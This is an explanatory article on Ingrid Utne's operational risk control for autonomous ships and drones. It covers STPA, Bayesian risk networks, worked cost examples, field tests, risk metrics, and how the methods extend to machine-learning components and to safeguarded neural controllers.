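# Ingrid Bouwer Utne's operational risk control and the safety of AI-driven autonomous systems

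## Why assess risk during operation and not only at design?

Ingrid Bouwer Utne is a professor of marine technology at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. She develops methods that let autonomous ships, underwater robots and drones assess their own risk while they run and adjust what they do. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists service as an operations officer on two Norwegian frigates, a doctorate in safety, reliability and maintenance, and membership of a study group that advised the US presidential commission on the Macondo oil blowout.

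Engineers normally assess a machine's risks at the design stage, before it enters service. They list what can go wrong, judge how likely and how bad each possibility is, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. Utne doubts that this is enough for a machine that makes its own decisions in surroundings nobody can fully describe in advance.

### Terms

Risk analysts often define risk by three questions that Kaplan and Garrick posed in 1981: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? In *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues (2026) write the answers as a set of triplets, R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ the damage. Some analysts multiply likelihood by damage and report a single number, which loses information. A loss of one million kroner every year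 and a loss of a hundred million once a century both average a million a year, but a shipowner would prepare for them differently.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident. In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues (2020) consider an unmanned ship with a supervisor ashore. They treat a collision with an obstacle as the accident and the ship's failure to keep a safe distance from one as the hazard. A ship can enter the hazardous state and leave it unharmed, which gives a chance to detect and correct the hazard before any damage occurs.

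The level of autonomy is how much of the sensing, planning and deciding the machine does instead of a person. Utne and her co-authors use a four-step scale that runs from automatic operation under remote control (level 1) through management by consent (2) and management by exception (3) to high autonomy (4). A guidance system that only relays an operator's commands is at level 1, while one that receives only a destination and plans the route itself is at level 4. The level can change between departure, transit and docking. At high levels, the software does most of the watching for danger that a person does at low levels.

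Supervisory risk control is Utne's term for giving the control software the ability to assess risk during operation and act on it. Its central component is an online risk model, which the system updates with sensor readings and other data. For example, an analyst working at design time can give the reliability of a ship's position estimate a fixed value, based on the quality of the equipment. An online model can follow the noise in each sensor's signal and lower that value when the ship loses its satellite fix, which is when the guidance system most needs an accurate value.

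### The case against stopping at design

Utne and colleagues observe that most risk analysis methods used in industry serve the design phase, with some exceptions. Researchers have developed dynamic risk assessments that revise their estimates as new data arrive, but they did not design them to guide an autonomous ship. Ships with dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses the thrusters to hold the vessel in place, already carry software that calculates whether the ship could keep its position after any single failure in the thrusters or the power supply. However, that software assumes static conditions and contains no risk model.

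Risk is also hard to assess at design because estimates of likelihood rely on the record of similar systems, and autonomous ships have almost none. The record of crewed ships is a poor substitute. In 2018, Thieme, Utne and Haugen reviewed 64 existing models of collision and grounding risk and found none directly suitable for autonomous ships. A year earlier, Wróbel and colleagues had concluded that removing the crew might make navigational accidents rarer but the consequences of fire and structural failure worse, so whether risk rises or falls depends on the type of accident.

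Complex software makes both problems harder because engineers have only a limited ability to verify that it will behave safely. It also undermines a common way of analysing risk, which is to break the system into components and ask how each can fail. A ship may have separate, redundant machinery so that one fault cannot disable everything, but a control system that commands all of it can spread a fault between the physically separate parts. Problems can also come from how components work together, even when none of them fails. In one of the 2020 scenarios, the guidance system tries to avoid another vessel by plotting a turn too sharp for the ship to follow.

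Criteria for acceptable risk are also difficult to apply during operation. The International Maritime Organization proposes a limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per year for crew on new ships and 10⁻⁵ for passengers and third parties. A naval architect can design a ship to meet these limits, but a controller cannot use them to choose between two routes around a fishing boat, because a yearly average gives almost no information about the next ten minutes.

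These arguments support different remedies. The failure of component-by-component analysis is a reason to use a better design-time method, such as STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Utne's group uses to look for hazards in the way a system is controlled. Limited experience and unverifiable software are a more direct reason to keep assessing risk after launch, because they leave the initial estimates uncertain however good the method is. The mismatch between yearly averages and momentary decisions seems the most robust argument, because it would hold even if the design-time figures were exactly right.

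In 2024 Utne also complained, in Norwegian SciTech News' *Autonomous vessels need to be more afraid of dying*, that developers often spend a long time on control systems and algorithms, "only for risk analyses to be introduced late in ...". She attributed this to "a bit of a silo mentality". Many people who work on control and AI already use the distance between vessels as a risk factor, she said, but distance alone does not cover grounding, fire, capsizing or sinking. This is one researcher's impression and is not based on a count, but Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, has described a similar problem. Its *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry* reports examples of weak risk management in both the development and the use of AI, and the regulator expects companies to address the competency gap between technology developers and safety experts. On this point Utne is asking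 for more risk analysis during design, which her own projects attempted by making risk models the starting point for the control algorithms.

### What a design-time assessment still does

Some decisions, such as whether to fit a ship with a second radar, have to be made before the machine goes to work. European law requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks before placing it on the market, and the review by Morozov and colleagues describes the procedure in the standard ISO 12100. The manufacturer first sets the limits of the machine, including its lifespan, its foreseeable misuse and the space it shares with people. The manufacturer then identifies the hazards, estimates the severity and probability of each, and compares the results with the criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer adds protection and repeats the assessment. The purpose is to decide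 whether the machine needs further safeguards and how to design them.

Utne's online model also depends on such an assessment. Her team first carries out an STPA and then turns the findings into a Bayesian network, a graph of causes and effects with probabilities attached. The hazards, their causes and the links between them are therefore all defined before the voyage. New sensor readings change the probabilities but do not add hazards that the analysts overlooked. In a small example from the 2020 case study, the suggested list of obstacle types has six entries: cargo, offshore, fishing, passenger, yacht and stationary. Drift ice has no entry of its own, although the authors mention elsewhere that it behaves differently from a sailboat as an obstacle.

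The claim to test is that a design-time assessment is insufficient, not that it is useless. The 2020 paper makes this plausible but does not test it. Utne and colleagues left the probabilities in their network for later work, did not validate the model or check how sensitive it was to its inputs, and described translating acceptance criteria into operational limits as an open challenge. They do say that the case study demonstrates the need for online risk models, since an error in the guidance system could lead to a hazardous manoeuvre and a warning about uncertain position could help to avoid it. This shows where up-to-date information would be valuable, but trials are needed to find out whether such a model can supply it reliably.

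### What other safety engineers say

In June 2024, the International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety brought 30 people from universities, regulators and companies to Kraków. One of its five discussions covered the move from design-focused assurance to operational safety. Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues (2025) report in *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* that participants agreed developers need metrics for monitoring safety during operation. They debated whether surrogate metrics, which stand in for accidents too rare to count, should inform real-time decisions about deployment. They also wanted safety work to draw on near-misses, which can only be observed in operation.

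The workshop's report also describes a drawback of relying on a cautious rule set at the design stage. Mobile robots in warehouses often stop whenever a person comes near, which is safe but disrupts the work. A robot that could estimate the danger of each encounter might stop less often, though the participants had no trial showing this.

The workshop participants worried most about software updates after release. A manufacturer can now send new software to a vehicle over the air, and an update that improves the vehicle can also make it unstable or open a security hole. The participants called for rigorous automated testing and continuous verification. Their discussions show that people who work on cars, nuclear plants and factory robots were considering the same problem. They don't independently confirm Utne's view, because she helped to organise the workshop and co-wrote the report, and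 Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues describe the event as invitation-only in *Proceedings To The International Workshop On Autonomous Systems Safety IWASS 2024*.

In their 2026 review, Andrey Morozov of the University of Stuttgart, who also helps to run the workshop, and his co-authors explain why updates can make a one-off risk assessment out of date. They examined 92 papers on industrial automation published between 1995 and 2023 (the journal version's abstract gives 95, up to October 2025). In a traditional factory, each machine does one job and its software rarely changes, so engineers assess the risk once, mostly by hand, before production starts. In a factory where software defines what the machines do, any update can change their behaviour significantly. The reviewers conclude that engineers must then repeat the analysis before every update.

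"Continuous" assessment thus has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Morozov's group wants engineers to redo the analysis whenever the system changes, while Utne wants the system to recalculate its risk whenever conditions change. Neither replaces the other. Suppose an update alters how a ship classifies obstacles. The online model will still receive sensor readings, but its estimate of how reliably the ship classifies obstacles will describe the old software, and more data about the weather or traffic will not correct it. The online model therefore needs to be reassessed after each update.

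The review also allows a rough check on the claim that most methods serve the design phase, because it sorts papers by the stage of a system's life at which each method applies. Fault trees, which trace a failure back to combinations of component faults, appear in fourteen papers under design and two under operation. STPA and ordinary Bayesian networks, the two ingredients of Utne's model, appear only under design, though a dynamic form of Bayesian network appears once under operation. Yet about as many kinds of method appear under operation as under design, including machine learning, fault injection and several kinds of probabilistic model. The imbalance therefore comes more from how rarely researchers use the methods during operation than from a lack of methods that could work there. The review covers factories and not ships, so it leaves out nearly all of Utne's own work.

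No single method in the review covers every feature of modern automated systems, and the more detailed methods require data that are hard to get. Published component failure rates are averages over many operating conditions, and they seldom distinguish a sensor that sends its reading late from one that is stuck on a single value. This lack of data limits both design-time and online models. For example, an online model can use live readings to detect fog, but it still requires a separate estimate of the probability that a camera misses a small boat in fog.

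Engineers with no visible tie to Utne's group have reached similar conclusions about other vehicles. In *Enhancing Continuous Risk Assessment*, Patel and Liggesmeyer object that existing functional safety standards for road vehicles assume static risk and a human driver responsible for safety, and they propose a repeating cycle of assessment for automated driving. In *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem (2022) doubt that designers can list every uncertainty. They want run-time monitors that recognise exposure to a hazardous condition nobody has yet identified, trigger an immediate safe reaction and start a redesign. Utne's network tracks hazards that analysts have already named, so it inherits a gap from the design phase that such a monitor would address, if anyone can make one work.

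### BREACH

Utne's current project, BREACH, aims to give risk-based control a stronger foundation. The European Research Council awarded it about NOK 29 million, enough for four doctoral and two postdoctoral positions, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *NOK 29 million to make robots smarter* (2024). NTNU's *ERC Advanced Grant BREACH* gives its dates as 1 December 2025 to 31 December 2029. According to the same page, there are "a few preliminary concepts" for coupling risk models with control algorithms and AI, but a fundamental framework for risk-based control and decision support, serving both the autonomous system and its human supervisors, "does not exist". Grant applicants have reason to stress a gap, but this judgement also covers the framework that Utne herself published in 2020.

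Utne plans to merge quantitative risk models with simulation and data-driven methods, as CORDIS's *A human-like perception system for marine applications* describes. She also plans to cover hardware, software, people and the environment in one framework. She chose marine applications because the problems are demanding and she has years of experience in the field. NTNU says the results "should be applicable to other application areas", but all the demonstrations it describes are marine.

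## How does an autonomous system estimate and control its own risk?

The framework that Utne and colleagues published in 2020 has four steps for the STPA and five for turning its findings into a Bayesian network. In their case study, an uncrewed ship must keep a zone around itself free of obstacles.

### Finding the hazards with STPA

STPA, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed, treats accidents as failures of control, in which the controllers, human or software, do not keep the system within its safety constraints. The analysts therefore begin by drawing the control structure (step S1). In the case study, a person ashore plans and supervises the voyage, a guidance system adapts the route, and an execution system passes commands to the steering, propulsion and power supply. The analysts also list the variables the guidance system needs. Utne and colleagues identify eight, including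 the ship's own position, the position and type of each obstacle, and what the obstacle is likely to do next.

In step S2 the analysts name the accident, the hazard and the safety constraint that would prevent them, which here is to keep the zone clear. Step S3 asks how a command could break that constraint. A controller can omit a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give one too early or too late, or apply one for too long or too short a time. Duration doesn't matter for a route update, which is a single event, but the other possibilities yield four unsafe control actions:

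- The guidance system issues a route that would bring an obstacle into the zone.
- It issues a safe route, but the ship fails to follow it.
- It issues no new route when the ship needs one.
- It issues the new route too late.

In step S4, the team looks for scenarios in which these could happen, and describes seven for the unsafe route. In one, the software classifies an iceberg as a cargo ship and predicts that it will give way. In another, the ship steers around several vessels and onto a route towards one it has failed to detect. Each scenario has its own causes. The iceberg might be misclassified because visibility is poor, the classification software is unreliable or that type of obstacle is hard to recognise.

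The case study covers only a small part of the ship. It analyzes one of the guidance system's four responsibilities and develops scenarios for one of the four unsafe control actions. A complete model would need a network for each unsafe action and a way to merge the networks where they share causes. The team left that work for later. STPA also doesn't rank the control actions, so analysts have to judge which causes deserve closer study.

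### Building the network

Each cause or effect in the Bayesian network is a node with a set of possible states. The hazard becomes the end node, and each unsafe control action becomes a node with an arrow pointing to the hazard (step B1). Each scenario becomes a high-level risk influencing factor, such as "obstacle classification", whose states are correct, wrong and no diagnosis (B2). The scenario's causes, such as visibility, become the input factors (B3).

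The analysts then have to check which factors each arrow connects. Misclassifying an iceberg is dangerous because it leads to a wrong prediction of the iceberg's movements, so in the case study that factor points to "prediction of obstacle intention" rather than directly to the unsafe route. Traffic density points to three factors, because heavy traffic makes other vessels less predictable, gives the sensors more chances to miss one, and leaves fewer safe routes.

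In step B4, the analysts fill in a probability table for every node. Each table has a row for every combination of the states of the node's causes, so each added cause multiplies its size. The prediction of obstacle intention has six input factors with two to six states each, which gives 972 combinations. Two high-level factors with three states each also influence it, which brings the total to 8,748. Utne and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and expect designers to balance accuracy against computing time.

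Analysts have to take many of the probabilities from expert judgement because there is so little operating experience. For *A Bayesian approach to risk modeling of autonomous subsea intervention operations* (2018), Hegde, Utne and colleagues held a workshop with industry experts to estimate the probabilities in a network that calculates how likely an underwater repair job is to be aborted. This lets analysts build a model where data are missing, but its output is only as good as the experts' estimates.

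Finally, the engineers decide which inputs to measure live, how often to refresh them and where to get the rest (B5). Traffic density, for example, needs frequent updates, while the technical condition of a passing tanker changes slowly and might have to come from a database.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and only two causes, which are independent. Poor visibility has a probability of 0.2 and heavy traffic 0.3. An unsafe route update carries a loss of 1,000 units. Slowing down carries a loss of 10 units and cuts the probability of an unsafe update by 60%.

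| Conditions | Share of the time | Probability of an unsafe update at normal speed | Expected cost of keeping speed | Expected cost of slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 0.001 | 1 | 10.4 |
| Heavy traffic only | 24% | 0.005 | 5 | 12 |
| Poor visibility only | 14% | 0.01 | 10 | 14 |
| Both | 6% | 0.05 | 50 | 30 |
| Average | | 0.00616 | 6.2 | 12.5 |

The average probability of an unsafe update is 0.56 × 0.001 + 0.24 × 0.005 + 0.14 × 0.01 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.00616. An analyst who has only this average would tell the ship to keep its speed, because the expected loss is 6.2 units if it does and 12.5 if it slows down. In fog and heavy traffic, the expected loss is 50 units if the ship keeps its speed and 30 if it slows down, so a ship that observes both should slow down. If it slows down only then, which is 6% of the time, its average loss falls from 6.2 to about 5.0 units and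 it makes 29% fewer unsafe updates.

The network also works with incomplete information. If the ship detects fog but has no traffic data, the probability of an unsafe update is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.022. Slowing down then has the lower expected loss, at 18.8 units against 22 for keeping normal speed. If the radar later shows that traffic is light, the probability drops to 0.01 and the ship can return to normal speed.

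Applying Bayes' theorem to the same network gives the probability of a cause given its effect. Fog and heavy traffic coincide 6% of the time, but they account for 0.003 of the 0.00616 total probability of an unsafe update. After an unsafe update, the probability that both were present is therefore 49%.

The example also shows how far off the experts' probabilities can be before the decision changes. Slowing down is the better choice whenever the probability of an unsafe update exceeds about 0.017. It would still be right in fog with heavy traffic if the experts' figure of 0.05 were almost three times too high. Their figure of 0.01 for fog alone has less room for error, because a true value of 0.02 would reverse the decision. Analysts can use this kind of sensitivity analysis to find the probabilities that most need better data.

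### From an estimate to a command

Utne and colleagues divide the control system into three layers. The supervisory layer plans the mission, the guidance layer handles waypoints and reference commands, and the execution layer controls the machinery. They place the online risk model in the supervisory layer but say all three layers must account for risk.

This placement helps distinguish their approach from fault-tolerant control, which mainly diagnoses internal faults at the execution layer and limits their consequences. If a thruster fails, for example, a fault-tolerant controller can shift the load to the others. A supervisory risk controller is also supposed to respond when risk rises without an internal fault, as when a ship enters thick fog.

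Thieme, Rokseth and Utne (2023), in *Risk-informed control systems for improved operational performance and decision-making*, identify four ways the risk estimate can influence the ship's behaviour: the risk model makes the decision directly, supplies an input to an optimisation algorithm, sets or changes a constraint on that algorithm, or adds information to the map that a route planner uses. The worked example uses the second, adding risk to the other costs and choosing the option with the lowest total cost. With a constraint, the ship could save any amount of time provided the probability of an unsafe update stayed below a limit. Bremnes, Thieme and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to Supervisory Risk Control of AUVs Applied to Under-Ice Operations*, use a constraint for an underwater robot travelling beneath ice. Their decision network adapts the robot's behaviour to get the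 most out of the mission within a set limit.

A controller can also use the risk model to look ahead. It simulates the ship's response to different commands, runs the risk model alongside each simulation and selects the commands with the lowest total cost. This method, called model predictive control, is common in industry. The cost function must set how much delay or fuel a given reduction in risk is worth, and Utne and colleagues call defining such functions "a major challenge". The worked example avoided the problem by assuming a price of 1,000 units.

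### Tests on ships

Johansen and Utne (2022), in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships*, built a controller that weighs risk against operating costs and can change a ship's active machinery, control mode and speed. In their case study, it chose the optimal combination of these as conditions changed along a route. They conclude that it makes better-informed decisions than existing ship control systems. This result is about the controller's choices, not accidents, and whether those choices are optimal depends on the risk model being right.

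A year later, Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023), in *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, added an electronic navigational chart and compared the system's behaviour with experimental data from a conventional crewed ship on two coastal routes. The controller's speed and manoeuvring were similar to the crew's. This comparison is useful because an overcautious risk model would have made the ship sail very slowly. It also suits the goal, which Utne and colleagues take from the classification society DNV GL, that autonomous ships should be as safe as conventional ships of the same type. But two routes are far too few to compare accident rates, and similar behaviour in ordinary sailing gives little information about rare emergencies.

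Johansen and colleagues also used temporal logic and Gaussian processes to verify the controller against safety and performance requirements. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues, 2023) describes how the two can be combined. Engineers write each requirement as a logical formula about how signals may change over time, such as "the distance to land always exceeds 100 metres". A computer then scores every simulation on the margin by which it meets or violates the requirement. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values between known points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, can estimate the scores of situations that nobody has simulated.

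The verification is more direct evidence of safety than the comparison with the crew, because it tests explicit requirements and can cover many more situations. However, its conclusions hold only for the requirements the engineers wrote down, and only if the simulator behaves like the real ship.

### Tests on drones

The most detailed published example is an inspection drone. Rothmund, Thieme and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Risk-Based Autonomy, with Applications to Contact-Based Drone Inspections*, simulated a drone that presses an ultrasound probe against metal walls to measure their thickness. When the drone gets no reading, the wall may be rusty and the drone should move on, or the sensor may be dirty and need maintenance. The drone cannot observe the cause directly. Its risk model is a dynamic decision network, a Bayesian network that repeats at each time step and includes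 the drone's own actions.

The software compares its options in minutes. Skipping a point costs 10, the extra time for a manual inspection. Attempting it has an expected cost of

t + h·p + 10·(1 − g),

where t is the inspection time, p the probability of uncontrolled contact with the wall, h the cost of such contact and g the probability of getting a reading. A normal inspection has t = 0.5 and h = 20, while a slower and safer one has t = 1 and h = 10. If p and g are the same for both, the safer inspection is the better choice once p exceeds 5%. Full maintenance takes 60 minutes, which the software spreads over the 30 inspections it expects before the next one.

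In the first of four scenarios, the drone's ultrasound sensor was broken. The drone failed three times to measure the first wall, then three times to measure the second. At first the network calculated that the walls were the more likely cause, because the example probabilities made an unmeasurable wall ten times as likely as a drone that could take no readings. As failures accumulated at different walls, the probability of a fault in the drone rose. After another failure at the third wall, the drone requested maintenance, and its next inspection succeeded. The software then recalculated the probable causes of the earlier failures and sent the drone back to the two walls it had skipped, where it obtained readings.

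When the simulated drone could not make controlled contact, it behaved more cautiously, leaving the first wall after one attempt and using the safer inspection at the next. In the other scenarios, it skipped walls that its laser scanner rated as poor, and it refilled its tank of contact gel when an inspection failed after a long run of successes.

These results show that the network can distinguish between hidden causes and act on the difference, but not that it reduces damage, because Rothmund and colleagues measured only the drone's behaviour and did not compare the network with another controller. They chose the probabilities as examples with ScoutDI, which makes the drone. One author sits on ScoutDI's board and owns shares in the company, and another had worked there part time. Rothmund and colleagues also say that an exhaustive set of if-then rules could produce similar behaviour in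 this case, though they expect such rules to scale badly.

Their network partly addresses hazards that nobody has listed, because it groups causes by effect and remedy. The group "a drone fault that prevents readings" covers a dirty sensor, a displaced sensor and anything else that prevents readings at several walls without disturbing the flight. The software can therefore respond sensibly to a fault that no analyst thought of, as long as maintenance would fix it. Grouping also keeps the tables smaller, as do the simple logical rules for combining causes. However, all the simulated faults fitted the groups, so the scenarios did not test what happens when a fault doesn't fit.

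The computation remains heavy. Finding the best policy means solving a partially observable Markov decision problem, in which the software plans its actions without knowing the true state of the world. This is intractable except for small problems, so the drone compares a few short strategies. Dhyani, Wang and colleagues (2024) base their method on such a model in *A POMDP model-based online risk mitigation method for autonomous inland vessels*. The drone's network also grows with every time step. The designers could drop the oldest steps, but the software could not then reconsider the walls it had skipped in them.

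*Supervisory Risk Control with Application to Industrial Drone Inspection* (Johansen, Utne and colleagues, 2022) reports tests by the same four researchers on a physical drone on a tether. They used STPA to build the network, and an optimiser adjusted the drone's maximum speed, safety distance and maximum vertical acceleration during flight to keep the risk acceptable. If no setting could achieve that, the system recommended that the operator abort the mission. The trials showed that the controller could combine real measurements over time and change the settings accordingly. They are stronger evidence than simulation that the method can run on a working machine, but they do not show how many accidents the controller prevents.

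### Choosing a risk metric

All of these controllers need a risk metric to minimise or keep below a limit. Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making*, compared three metrics on an uncrewed surface vessel that follows an underwater robot. Expected economic loss multiplies the probability of each outcome by its cost. Individual risk is the probability that a particular person dies. Hazardous event probability is the chance of entering a dangerous state, regardless of the consequences. In simulations and in field trials in the Trondheimsfjord, the choice of metric influenced the path the vessel planned, so designers have reason to choose carefully. However, the study compared only the metrics and the planned paths, so it does not establish which metric prevents the most harm.

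A hypothetical case shows why the paths can differ. Suppose a vessel can pass close to either a fish farm or a kayaker, with the same chance of a collision. Hazardous event probability then gives no reason to prefer either route. Expected economic loss is lower on the route past the kayaker, unless the designer has put a high price on a life, while individual risk is lower on the route past the fish farm.

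Hazardous event probability is easier to estimate because it leaves out the uncertain steps between the hazard and the final damage. Utne and colleagues describe a similar practice in the offshore oil and gas industry, which counts the loss of main safety functions. On a ship, these would include hull integrity and the collision avoidance system. But such a metric ignores how bad the outcome would be.

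In *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Utne (2025) says that a risk metric for a control system and its human supervisor should combine information about place and time, cover both instantaneous and long-term risk, and account for uncertainty. A route with a low risk per minute may still be more dangerous if it takes three times as long. Uncertainty matters because a single probability can leave out what the ship could still find out. In the worked example, the figure for fog with unknown traffic is 0.022, but the true value is either 0.01 or 0.05. Slowing down at once has an expected loss of 18.8 units. Checking the traffic first would lower this to 16, so a radar sweep is worth doing if it adds no more than 2.8 units.

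## Which of these methods work when the system is built on machine learning?

The worked example assumed that the ship can detect poor visibility. On a real ship, this may depend on a camera and a classifier, which is software that engineers train on labelled images instead of programming with rules. A trained neural network may also steer the ship, or the whole system may be a general-purpose AI agent, a program that works on open-ended tasks and chooses its own actions.

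Experts build most of Utne's risk models by hand. Utne and colleagues call supervisory risk control a contribution to improved artificial intelligence, but they mean that a risk model helps the ship plan and make deliberate choices. They note that software can learn a Bayesian network from data, but risk analysts typically rely on subjective knowledge. One exception is a 2025 article, listed on Utne's NTNU staff page, in which she and Spencer Dugan use regression on ship-tracking data to identify risk influencing factors. Utne and colleagues also warn in the 2020 paper that systems with the ability to learn will be even harder to test, because engineers cannot simulate everything that may happen or predict how the system will respond.

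That paper sets four requirements for supervisory risk control, which can be used to check how far the method applies to systems built on machine learning. The verdicts in this table are inferences from those requirements, not findings by Utne's group.

| Designers must be able to | Camera classifier feeding the risk model | Neural network controller with a safeguard | General-purpose AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
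| Know the hazards and their causes | Holds for hazards, in part for causes | Holds for physical hazards | In part, if the task is narrow |
| Observe the causes during operation | In part, because reports can be wrong | Holds while position and speed data are reliable | In part, and the agent may affect the monitoring |
| Know the dangerous combinations | In part | In part, through physical limits | Fails for open-ended tasks |
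| Estimate their effect on risk | In part, and worst in unfamiliar conditions | In part, as a safety margin and not a probability | Fails for catastrophic outcomes |

### A learned component that feeds the risk model

Analysts can still start with STPA when a ship uses a trained camera classifier to recognize obstacles, because the ship's hazards and the accidents they can lead to, such as a collision, are the same as with hand-written software. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 papers that used STPA on systems with learned components, including five papers about autonomous ships. Seventeen of the 31 modified STPA or combined it with another method.

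The causes are harder to find. According to Qi and colleagues' review, 29 of the 31 papers analysed only the system in operation, although a classifier's errors can originate in its data, training or design. All 31 treated the trained model as a single block. Qi and colleagues therefore propose DeepSTPA, which extends the control diagram to data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and to the individual layers of the neural network. Ordinary STPA traces a misclassified iceberg to poor visibility or an unreliable classifier, but DeepSTPA could trace it further, to a shortage of icebergs in the training images.

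Qi and colleagues tried their extension on an automatic emergency braking system and compared it with an earlier STPA of such a system. They mainly compared how much of the control structure each method covered, reasoning that analysts who model more control actions may find more unsafe ones. This does not establish that the additional causes matter for safety. Also, no sensor on the ship can monitor a shortage of iceberg images in the training data. Knowing about the shortage can prompt developers to collect more images, or analysts to assume a lower reliability in icy water, but it does not give the online model a new live input.

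The 2020 network already has inputs for visibility and for the reliability of obstacle classification. If a classifier supplies the visibility reading, the model also needs the probability that the reading is wrong.

Suppose the ship is in fog and heavy traffic, but the classifier reports good visibility. The model gives a 0.005 probability of an unsafe route update when the true figure is 0.05. The ship keeps its speed because it calculates an expected loss of 5 units. The real expected loss is 50, and slowing down would have reduced it to 30. Now suppose the model allows a probability q that visibility is poor despite the good report. The probability of an unsafe update becomes

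0.005(1 − q) + 0.05q = 0.005 + 0.045q.

Slowing down has the lower expected cost when this probability exceeds about 0.0167, which happens when q is above about 26%. In heavy traffic, slowing down needlessly in clear weather costs 7 units and keeping speed in fog costs 20, so the threshold for q is 7/(7 + 20), or about 26%. In light traffic the ship should keep its speed whatever q is, because the probability would reach only 0.01 even if fog were certain.

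The same wrong report is therefore harmful in heavy traffic but harmless in light traffic, so the classifier's error rate alone does not measure danger. Engineers from aviation, the car industry and machine learning reached a similar conclusion at a 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that participants considered a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system. Participants wanted performance metrics for the learned component and a systematic way to combine them into metrics for the system. The calculation above does this for one decision, but only because the example has two causes and somebody has supplied q.

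The value of q depends on how common fog is as well as on the share of foggy scenes that the classifier misses. In the example, visibility is poor 20% of the time, so even a broken classifier that always reports good visibility would give a q of 20%, and the ship would keep its speed. If a forecast raises the probability of fog to 60%, the classifier's quality can change the decision. Suppose it never reports fog in clear weather but misses a quarter of foggy scenes. There is then a 15% chance of fog and a good report, and a 40% chance of clear weather and a good report, so q = 0.15/0.55, or 27%, and the ship should slow down. If the classifier missed only a tenth of foggy scenes, q would be 13% and the ship should keep its speed.

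Developers estimate the miss rate by testing the classifier on labelled images and counting its errors. The estimate is reliable only for similar images, and they may have no labelled images taken in freezing sea smoke or with salt on the lens. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, describe the same difficulty at the Norwegian energy company Equinor. Systems that predict faults have plenty of data from normal operation but little from abnormal conditions or incidents. Their performance can also decline over time as operating data drift away from the training data. The estimate of q is therefore least reliable in the unusual conditions where it matters most.

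More readings from the same camera may not help. Ten reports of good visibility through a salt-covered lens are hardly better than one, because the same fault affects them all. A sensor that works differently could provide more information. If the radar shows a large ship a kilometre ahead and the camera detects nothing, that disagreement is a reason to raise q. Designers could also have the system raise q automatically when images look unlike the training data, but they would need a reliable way to detect such images and would have to accept that the system would sometimes slow down unnecessarily.

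Equinor's framework lets engineers place such a component in an existing risk analysis. It starts from safety barriers, the technical systems and human tasks that prevent an accident or limit its consequences. An AI application can be a barrier itself, for instance if it shuts down equipment in an emergency, or it can influence how well another barrier or an operator performs. The ship's visibility classifier is of the second kind, since it affects collision avoidance without steering the ship. Ringstad and colleagues prefer this approach to testing a model's predictions under laboratory-like conditions, which leaves out the operation around it. So far they have set out principles, and they say that practical tools still need work.

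Other Norwegian researchers, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), make a related criticism in *The Missing Variable*. They argue that existing risk evaluation methods do not account for how people, technology and organisations interact when AI assists human operators in safety-critical work. Utne has addressed the division between safety science and AI in a chapter with Lee and Kim, *Bridging the risk awareness gaps between the safety science and AI domains*, which NTNU lists as a 2026 publication and which offers a perspective with engineering applications.

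### A learned controller inside fixed limits

When a neural network steers the machine, analysts cannot list the reasons behind its commands, but they can put an independent safeguard between the network and the machine. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to this arrangement for a hypothetical flight test. A network trained by trial and error in simulation would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues note that traditional verification of an autonomous controller may require hundreds of billions of hours of testing, which is impractical.

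At each moment the network proposes a command, u_des. The safeguard finds the closest command u that meets every safety constraint:

minimise ‖u_des − u‖² subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every constraint i,

where x is the state of the aircraft. A safe command passes through unchanged, and an unsafe one changes as little as possible.

The constraints have to look ahead, because an aircraft can be at a permitted distance and still be closing too fast to avoid a collision. If h is the remaining margin, the safeguard requires

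dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. For example, take α(h) = 0.1h, with h in feet and time in seconds. With 500 feet to spare, the margin may shrink by up to 50 feet per second. With 50 feet it may shrink by up to 5, and with none it may not shrink at all.

Hobbs and colleagues identify six hazards, including flying too close to another aircraft, losing control and leaving the permitted airspace. The main hazards concern the aircraft's physical state, so analysts can define them without understanding the neural network. The safeguard can block a turn towards the lead aircraft whatever the reason for the turn. Utne's network requires analysts to know which combinations of causes are dangerous. Here, knowing how the aircraft moves replaces much of that knowledge.

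The engineers also list four soft constraints, such as keeping the wingman's nose at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail at close range. They would train the network to meet these but would not strictly enforce them in flight. This resembles the choice in Utne's controllers between adding risk to an option's cost and setting a limit on the risk.

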